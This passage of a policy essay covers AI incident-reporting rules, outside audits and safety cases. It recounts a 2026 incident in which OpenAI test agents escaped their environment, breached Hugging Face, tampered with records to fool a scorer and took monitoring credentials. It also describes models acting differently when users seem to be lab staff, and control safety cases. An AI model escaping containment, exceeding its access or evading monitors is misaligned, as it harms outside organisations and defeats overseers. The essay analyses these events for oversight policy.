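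The need for a causal link works well when a robot injures a worker, but badly when a system becomes slightly worse for many people, which is a common result of distribution shift. If a scan-reading program starts to miss 12% of tumours instead of 10%, no single missed tumour is clearly the program's fault. Monitoring under Article 72 should reveal the increase, but Article 73 may never require a report. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's device rules have their own system for reporting injuries. Both articles start to apply with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest.

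For general-purpose models with systemic risk, Article 55 already requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports and adds a category for serious cybersecurity breaches. After a first report, signatories commit to sending an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They also commit to monitoring models after release, for example through user feedback, bug bounties and public forums.

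California's SB 53 uses a much narrower definition. A "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a model or tampering with its weights if either causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting this kind of incident.

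| Rule | Incident | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authority | 2 days |
| | A death | National authority | 10 days |
| | Other serious incidents, in most cases | National authority | 15 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | 5 days |
| | Other serious incidents | AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days, as under Article 73 |
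| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| | One that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | New York State | 72 hours |

The EU's deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, California's from when the developer discovers it, and New York's from when the developer determines that it has occurred. These rules mostly don't require reports of near misses, where a system did something dangerous but luck prevented harm. One exception is that California and New York require developers to report deception that counts as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. Near misses are more common than accidents, so reports of them would show a regulator much earlier which unfamiliar situations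 cause trouble.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had released by late August, was also involved.

OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet when it wasn't supposed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the same cybersecurity test. The on-call responders advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

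Hugging Face was breached between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert went off at OpenAI, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the test runs. They connected the two events on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

Detection was slow. The alert that led OpenAI to the breach came eight days after the breach began. But the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the people who looked into it let the test continue. A better monitor would have helped only if they had also responded differently.

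Their decision was harder to get right at the time than it looks now, because on-call staff see many harmless alerts and strange activity is normal in a test of hacking skills. Still, pausing the test would have delayed some of OpenAI's research without affecting any customers, while letting it continue put other companies at risk. When the possible harms are that unequal, it makes sense to pause even if the alarm is probably false.

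Information also didn't reach the right people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July outage didn't understand the significance of the earlier activity. Outsiders can't easily check this part of OpenAI's account. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that investigated at OpenAI's request, looked only at events from 7 to 13 July.

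OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test to measure the most its models could do. This is reasonable for safeguards that change a model's behaviour, since testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. In later experiments, the usual product instructions and software cut the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. But OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on these tests either, even though a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning needn't interfere with the measurement. A developer has more reason than usual to monitor a test when it has removed other safeguards.

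OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It also reran its "auto-review" system on a sample of the runs. In this system, a second model checks risky actions before an agent takes them, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. It also published no false-alarm rates, so nobody outside the company can tell how many other pages the security team would have received that day.

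The agents also tried to evade checks. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood found that the agents had made a large effort to tamper with records of their own actions, mainly to fool the program that scored the test. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its monitors read. But the agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Logs and monitors therefore have to be kept somewhere the model can't reach, even after it has escaped its intended environment.

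OpenAI has since made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models of Astra's class, the rule also covers all other tool use. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its tests, and it is writing clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run.

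The 30-minute rule seems the most important of these changes, because it reverses the default that applied on 27 June. It will be expensive if false alarms are common, and staff under pressure may start declaring alerts false just before the 30 minutes run out. A regulator could guard against that by asking for the number of severe alerts, the number that led to a pause, and the number that were dismissed but later turned out to be real.

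### How the reporting duties would have applied

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code of Practice. If the Code covers this incident, the breach of Hugging Face would almost certainly count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. OpenAI linked its models to the breach on 20 July, so it would have had until 25 July. It told the public on 21 July, but a public post isn't a report to the AI Office. The Next Web reports that Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

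So a company could miss a breach for a week and still report it on time. The clock could start at the first credible alert instead, but that would give companies a reason to set their monitors to raise fewer alerts. It would be better to keep the current deadlines and also require a minimum standard of monitoring, including a maximum time between an alert and a decision by someone with the power to stop the system.

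The OECD's automated tracker entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, labels the event a disruption of critical infrastructure, which would cut the Code's deadline to two days. This label seems wrong because the Code requires the disruption to be serious and irreversible. The disagreement matters because a company has to choose a category within hours, when it knows least about what happened.

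California law might not have required OpenAI to report the incident. No deaths or injuries are known, and the damage appears to be far below $1 billion. The agents did use deception, but mostly against an automated scorer, and it is debatable whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it did, SB 53 would have given OpenAI 15 days to report it. The RAISE Act would have given it three days, but wasn't yet in force.

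### Whether the law covers models used only inside a company

The AI Act mostly regulates models once a company has placed them on the EU market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this leaves a gap, because the model behind most of the intrusion was never on the market.

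The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an escape that nobody planned. A recital (an introductory passage that courts use to interpret the Act) is more useful to the Commission. It exempts a company's own model from the rules for models when the company uses it purely for internal processes, but only if those processes aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and people's rights aren't affected. A lab that relies on an unreleased model to write the code for its chatbot might not qualify for this exemption.

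*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) found that the AI Act can apply to some research despite the Act's exceptions for research. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume the Act doesn't cover models they keep in-house.

The Commission began by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August 2026, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. It then turned to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent further requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

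Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and calls it a stretch to say that an agent has been put into service because it escaped from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews report for which Scannell and the official were interviewed.

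Scannell seems to have the better reading of the text, at least for a model that no company ever offered to anyone. The comparison with a virus explains why somebody should regulate these tests, but an escape doesn't place a product on the market. The Commission has a stronger argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also argue that a company that sells frontier models has to assess risks that arise while it develops them. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), people familiar with the matter have made a similar suggestion, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

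As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc reports that it could do so in December or January, and that a spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies. A fine could reach 3% of yearly sales. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, after the Hugging Face breach and a year after the duties took effect.

SB 53 covers internal use more clearly. Large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. Both requirements apply before any release, but the summaries are confidential, and the law doesn't require a company to stop using a model that it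 finds dangerous.

Exempting internal use from the law made more sense when a model could do little harm before it had customers. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) lists similar incidents at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, all during tests. Each test put outside organisations at risk without their knowledge. A clear rule would keep ordinary experiments exempt but require monitoring and incident reports whenever a frontier model has tools that could affect outsiders. The exemption could still protect university researchers, who rarely run such models on the scale these companies do.

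### Privacy, cost and published weights

Monitoring a chatbot means reading what people tell it, which may include an illness, an affair or a plan to leave their employer. False alarms increase the loss of privacy. In the earlier example, reviewers would read about 100 harmless conversations for every real failure they found, and the most private ones may be among the most likely to trigger a false alarm.

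Developers can make monitoring less intrusive by removing names before review, deleting unflagged logs sooner and showing reviewers only the part of a conversation that caused the alert. The Code of Practice encourages such techniques, but each also removes evidence. A reviewer who sees only one message about poison may not be able to tell whether the user is writing a novel or planning to harm someone. Some business customers insist that the developer keep none of their data, which leaves any monitoring to the deployer. Article 72 also exempts sensitive operational data from police forces, so providers may learn least about one of the uses where mistakes do the most harm.

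Reviewing everything is also expensive. A monitor that needs a tenth of the computing power of the model it watches adds 10% to the cost of every request, not counting reviewers' pay. A developer could instead review a random 1% of replies. For 10 million replies, that sample would contain about 35 cases of calculator hacking, which is plenty to detect it. But if a failure occurred only 100 times, the sample would have a 37% chance of missing every case. It seems sensible to review every action of an agent that can move money or change other people's systems, and to sample ordinary chat.

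Developers that publish a model's weights lose most of these options. Copies run on other people's computers, so the developer has no logs, can't see a change in use and can't withdraw the model when something goes wrong. The developer can still collect reports from users and follow public forums, and the companies that host popular open models can monitor their customers. None of this covers someone who runs a copy at home. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon match the abilities of the models in the Hugging Face incident.

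A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could first offer the model only through its own servers, monitor it for several months, and publish the weights if nothing serious turned up. This would provide evidence from real use before publication, which cannot be reversed. The evidence would not cover people retraining the published model to remove its safeguards, since nobody could do that to the hosted version.

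## Audits by outsiders

Developers run most of the tests and monitors on their own systems, and they benefit when the results look good. An outside auditor can check whether a developer followed its own procedures, repeat its tests, or judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion that a system is safe. That judgement matters most for unfamiliar situations, but the audit laws that US states passed in 2026 mostly concern procedures. The auditors with the deepest access work under voluntary agreements, and developers can still withhold some of the auditors' findings.

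### Three jobs and the access they need

Suppose a company promises to test each version of its sepsis model at five hospitals. An auditor checking procedures looks for records of the five tests. An auditor repeating the tests runs the model on the same patients' data. An auditor judging the conclusion asks whether tests at five hospitals justify selling the model to 500, and which kinds of hospital the tests left out.

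| Job | Access needed | Bearing on unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|
| Checking procedures | Internal records and staff | Indirect: shows whether the promised tests and monitoring happened |
| Repeating tests | The model, the test data and computing power | Little, unless the auditor adds new cases |
| Judging the conclusion | All of these, plus incident reports and details of the safeguards | Direct: can question what the tests left out |

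Checking records takes little work. If a developer has misreported 5% of its test results, an auditor who compares 60 random ones with the original logs has a 95% chance of finding at least one error, because 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. This chance hardly depends on the total number of results. But the sample comes from results that the developer reported, so it can't reveal a test that went badly and was left out. To find that, the auditor needs the computer logs or an employee who remembers the test.

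Repeating a test can expose mistakes and dishonesty, but it doesn't reduce *q*, the share of real use that nobody tested. To reduce *q*, an auditor has to add its own test cases. It may also need a version of the model without safeguards, to learn what the model could do if someone bypassed them.

Auditors can rarely judge a conclusion from documents alone. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team.

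*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the usual levels of access. The developer's own teams see everything, hired auditors see documents and test the system under controlled conditions, and independent researchers can only send inputs and study the outputs. Still, researchers and ordinary users often find behaviour that never appears in a controlled test, so a good auditor would want their reports too.

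Auditors also have to consider how they appear to the model. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. According to Krywko, the average effect was small, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. Older models' reasoning sometimes mentioned recognising the person, but newer models' reasoning doesn't. An auditor working inside a lab should therefore run some tests that appear to come from an ordinary customer.

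### What the states passed in 2026

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year.

Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a developer complies with the section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the audit mainly checks procedures. But the section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. To check this properly, an auditor would have to ask whether the developer had reasonable grounds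 for its claims, which comes close to judging its conclusion. Auditors might not read their task so broadly, because their report only has to describe whether the developer "substantially complied".

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The law doesn't mention interviewing staff or running the model. The developer can restrict copying and note-taking, and can make the auditor read the materials only on its premises. These limits protect secrets worth billions, but they make it harder for the auditor to recheck an analysis later.

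The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but it must generally describe the kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue.

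Some of these terms came from late amendments that addressed concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators and others. The Daily Herald reports that the amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of an audit and the protection of company secrets. Lawmakers also delayed the law from 2027 to 2028.

California passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires developers to hire them. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The law's final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives developers one incentive to use these auditors. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor carried out an audit under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

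The legislature narrowed SB 813's definition of an audit before passing the bill. In an earlier version, described by the California State Assembly, an audit could also mean assessing a model against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted definition covers only the internal controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California will choose these organisations for their skill in assessing risk, but the audits it defines are mostly about controls.

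The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that auditors register by providing information about their business and methods, and don't have to pass an exam. Their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. This rule is valuable for unfamiliar situations because it lets a reader see what the auditor never examined. But the report goes to the company that commissioned it, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

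Virginia's HB 797 only told a legislative commission to study whether the state should develop a framework for verification organisations, and to report by 1 November 2026, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026). The General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) set aside $25,000 for the study.

Illinois will need auditors on the day California's criteria are due and a year before California's registry has to open. Illinois's first auditors will probably have to work out for themselves what a competent audit requires.

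### The White House accord

Six companies have promised the federal government that they will hire auditors sooner than that. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

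By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, since the auditor has no deadline to finish. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a company that misses a date faces no penalty under it.

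That judgment seems a little harsh, because the audits would start about a year before Illinois requires any. A company that publicly promises an audit will also find it awkward to explain why it hasn't had one. But the accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois law. Developers can comply with that law by following federal rules only if those rules require audits at least roughly as strict as Illinois's own, and a voluntary promise probably doesn't meet that condition.

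### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators already have more access than any of these laws would give them. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

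OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay can matter as much as a redaction. If an assessor finds a problem a week before a release and publishes two months later, millions of people will have used the model before the public learns of it.

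METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and concluded that it understated how much the company's research was accelerating. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Someone testing only the released models might have noticed the improvement, but could hardly have worked out its cause.

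This kind of finding can undermine a safety conclusion even if every test behind it was sound. Suppose a developer argues that its safeguards will be adequate until its models reach a certain level of ability, and expects them to reach it in six months. If progress is twice as fast as expected, the argument holds for only three months. Rerunning the old tests would not reveal the error, because it is in an assumption about the future.

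Five days after METR's estimate, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

METR's report also shows that even a narrow right to redact can remove a lot. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, since the evidence might well have sped up the race that worried METR's readers. But without the evidence, those readers have to take METR's word for the result. A second auditor, chosen by a regulator, could read the full evidence and publish only whether it supports the finding.

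### Who pays, who chooses and who can redact

Illinois forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor every year, so an auditor that hopes to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient even if its fee is fixed.

California's AB 1405 addresses another incentive, the prospect of a job. It bars auditors from negotiating for employment with a company while they are auditing it, and from auditing their own earlier work. An early version would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that provision. This was arguably reasonable, because few people have the skills for this work and a ban would discourage some of them. But auditors who hope to work for the company later may be reluctant to criticize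 it.

A regulator could remove much of the pressure by assigning the auditors itself. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid the firms that audited their pollution. The experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Rechecking would be harder for AI audits, because judging a model is much harder than measuring smoke, but the other changes should still work. Illinois already plans to charge large developers the cost of running its law, and a similar charge could pay for auditors.

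Embedded evaluators face a different, social pressure. Commenting in September on a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Chiodo said that people who get a desk and go to staff drinks would find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Amodei had said that Anthropic couldn't redact a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects redactions to be made for political and commercial reasons.

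METR published its uncomfortable estimate three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement. That is some evidence against capture, but three weeks is too short to prove much. Rotating the staff every year or so would help prevent capture. The arrangement is weaker than the comparison with bank examiners suggests, because an examiner works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank. METR can publish criticism, but it can't order Anthropic to change anything, and no law prevents Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

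Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings weren't about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

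Outsiders can't tell from these accounts which side is right. Either way, other employees may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's question. Illinois's law wouldn't clearly protect them. It bars retaliation against safety staff who report certain dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside auditors. Adding auditors to that list, and telling staff in writing what they may discuss, would be a simple improvement.

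### The comparison with financial auditing

Supporters of AI audits often point to accounting. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that accounting firms stake their reputations on the accounts they sign, and that a single fraud can destroy a firm. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its losses. The example only partly supports the argument, because Andersen approved the accounts even though it had a strong reputation to lose.

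Financial auditing also has broad agreement about what counts as evidence, which AI auditing lacks. If a company claims to have $10 million in a bank account, the auditor can ask the bank. Nobody can confirm in the same way how a model will behave in a situation that hasn't happened yet.

Even when the data exist, auditors can disagree because they lack a common standard. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The developer replied that the same score implied the same risk for both groups.

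Both can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, the tool flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of those it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but a person in group A who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group. This tool would pass an audit using the developer's measure and fail one using ProPublica's. More access to the model wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the auditors disagree about what the model should do.

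Vadlamani and colleagues point out that safety is less well defined than fairness, and much research on it proceeds as if people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. California's AB 1405 is more realistic and requires recognised standards only to the extent that appropriate ones are available.

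SB 813's working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, may help to produce standards. The engineers will know what is feasible, but their employers would benefit from standards that are easy to meet.

### Grading the audit

Without a common standard, "audit" can mean anything from reading documents for two weeks to spending a year with a developer's staff and models. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, who founded the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. The levels range from examining a system for a limited time to checking it continuously, in ways meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors.

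A scale like this would make audits easier to compare, and a regulator could demand a higher level for more dangerous systems. It could also mislead people, because the level describes how thoroughly someone checked a claim, not how much the claim covers. For example, a top-level audit might confirm that a model refuses requests for nerve gas recipes in English, but it would provide little evidence about requests in other languages and none about the model's tax advice. A certificate should therefore state the claim and the conditions it covers next to the level.

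### Whether audits only certify paperwork

Critics can object that most of these audits will confirm only that a developer followed the framework it wrote for itself, while the public will conclude that the model is safe. In Illinois, a developer will find the audit easier to pass if its framework promises less.

One reply is that bad procedures cause real failures. During the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors weren't running, and the company has since had to write clearer rules on who can stop a test. An auditor could have found both problems without running a model. SB 315 requires auditors to assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real power, so an audit under that law might well catch similar problems.

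Findings about a company's procedures also stay useful longer than test results. The results of an annual test of one version may be out of date within weeks, while a finding that the company tests every update properly can remain useful until the next audit.

These replies seem right, and they show that procedural audits are worth having. But they don't answer the objection for unfamiliar situations, where a company can follow a sensible procedure perfectly and still never test the case that goes wrong. The auditor needs time and computing power to run its own tests in conditions the developer didn't choose.

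An outside audit can provide useful evidence even if it covers only a modest number of situations. An auditor could list many kinds of situations that the developer hasn't tested, pick 20 at random and test the model thoroughly in each. If the model handles all 20, the rule of three puts the share of kinds on the list that it would mishandle below about 15%. If it handles all of a random 60, the bound falls to 5%. Neither figure would justify letting a model run a power station, but a developer's own records can't provide any such bound. If the model fails in several of the 20, the regulator learns that the developer's tests have probably missed many more.

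## Safety cases and how much proof to demand

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can combine test results, limits, monitoring and audits, and it shows which step in the reasoning depends on behaviour carrying over to a new situation. Lawmakers have to decide how convincing the argument must be and what happens when nobody can make one that convincing. The second decision matters more for unfamiliar situations, because evidence about them is always incomplete. No American or European law yet requires the developer of a general-purpose model to convince a regulator that the model is safe enough before releasing it, and in late 2026 companies and politicians were arguing about whether the law should.

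### An agent that starts paying invoices

Suppose a wholesaler has used an AI agent for a year to sort emails from suppliers, and now wants it to pay their invoices too. Before allowing this, the wholesaler writes a safety case whose main claim is that the expected cost of the agent's mistakes over the next six months is at most $50,000. The wholesaler divides this claim into five subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
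|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent can lose serious money only by making wrong payments | A workshop with the accounts staff, and records of past losses | It could also leak suppliers' bank details |
| 2. On past invoices, it pays wrongly at most once in 1,000 | 3,000 replayed invoices without a wrong payment | The person checking the results missed some errors |
| 3. It will do no worse on the next six months' invoices | Tests on suppliers and months that the team hadn't used before | Fraudsters will write invoices designed to fool an AI agent |
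| 4. Payment software blocks any payment above $10,000 and stops the agent after 5,000 payments | Inspection of the code, and attempts to get past it | The agent finds another way to pay |
| 5. Nobody will change the agent or its tools | A contract with the developer | The developer withdraws that version |

If all five subclaims hold, the agent makes at most 5,000 payments, gets at most five wrong on average, and loses at most $10,000 on each error, so the average total loss is at most $50,000. If any subclaim fails, the argument no longer supports the main claim.

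The case also lists assumptions, which the wholesaler accepts without collecting evidence. One might be that every invoice comes from a domestic supplier. Because the assumption is written down, everyone can see that if the wholesaler starts buying from abroad, the case no longer holds and somebody has to review it.

Engineers call the doubts in the last column "defeaters". For each one, the wholesaler can look for evidence against it, change the system, or explain why it accepts the risk. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask for "indefeasible" assurance, which roughly means that the team has dealt with every credible doubt and doesn't expect new information to change the decision. This is a very high standard for an AI agent, because unfamiliar situations provide that kind of information.

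### Why five good parts can make a weak whole

By the rule of three, the 3,000 clean replays support the second subclaim with 95% confidence. Suppose the wholesaler is also 95% confident in each of the others. If the five are independent, its confidence that all of them hold is:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

They may not be independent. In the worst case, the 5% chances of failure never overlap, so they add up, and the confidence falls to:

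1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75

Five subclaims at 95% confidence each therefore guarantee only 75% confidence in the whole. To guarantee 95%, the wholesaler needs 99% for each subclaim. For the second, that means about 4,600 clean replays instead of 3,000, which the wholesaler can easily run using old invoices.

The third subclaim is the hardest to support because it assumes that behaviour in a replay will carry over to a live task the agent has never done. Replaying old invoices cannot establish this, however many are used. A more realistic confidence in this subclaim might be 70%. If the five subclaims are independent, 99% confidence in each of the other four then gives only about 67% confidence in the overall claim, and perfect evidence for those four would raise it only to 70%.

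The wholesaler could collect more evidence, for example by having a person approve the first 1,000 payments. But fraudsters may turn up only after the person has stopped checking. The wholesaler could instead change the system so that the argument depends less on the third subclaim. If ordinary software releases a payment only when it matches an order and a delivery, the agent's reaction to a strange invoice matters much less. I expect the second approach to work better for most agents that handle money. The safety case is useful mainly because it shows which subclaim the argument should depend on less.

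### Safety cases for frontier models

Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led engineers to doubt that following design rules was enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI developer could use one. The developer writes the case before a major decision such as a release, someone independent reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. The system is presumed unsafe until the case shows otherwise. The case has to show that the developer followed its own safety framework and explain why following it makes the model safe.

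The example relies on an inability argument, the claim that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Such arguments carry over to new situations fairly well. A model that can't help a tester design a virus probably can't help anyone else do it either, provided the tester tried hard enough. New tools can add abilities later, so the example includes a safety margin for a year of better tools and prompting and for some further training. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

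Inability arguments stop working once models can do dangerous things, and after the Hugging Face breach no leading developer could plausibly argue that its models lack dangerous hacking abilities. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the model won't misuse its abilities. Both arguments depend much more than inability arguments do on behaviour in untested situations.

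*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) works through an argument from safeguards for a hypothetical AI agent that is used inside an AI company and must not smuggle out sensitive data. A red team builds models that try to do so in a copy of the workplace, and the developer measures how often the safeguards stop them. The argument holds only if the red team has brought out the model's full abilities, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the copy, and the developer extrapolates cautiously from the results. The second condition is the same as the wholesaler's third subclaim.

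Developers have also published assessments of real models. In October 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models and judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR agreed with that conclusion but not with every step of the argument. METR could criticise both this report and the August 2026 one partly because Anthropic had written down its reasoning.

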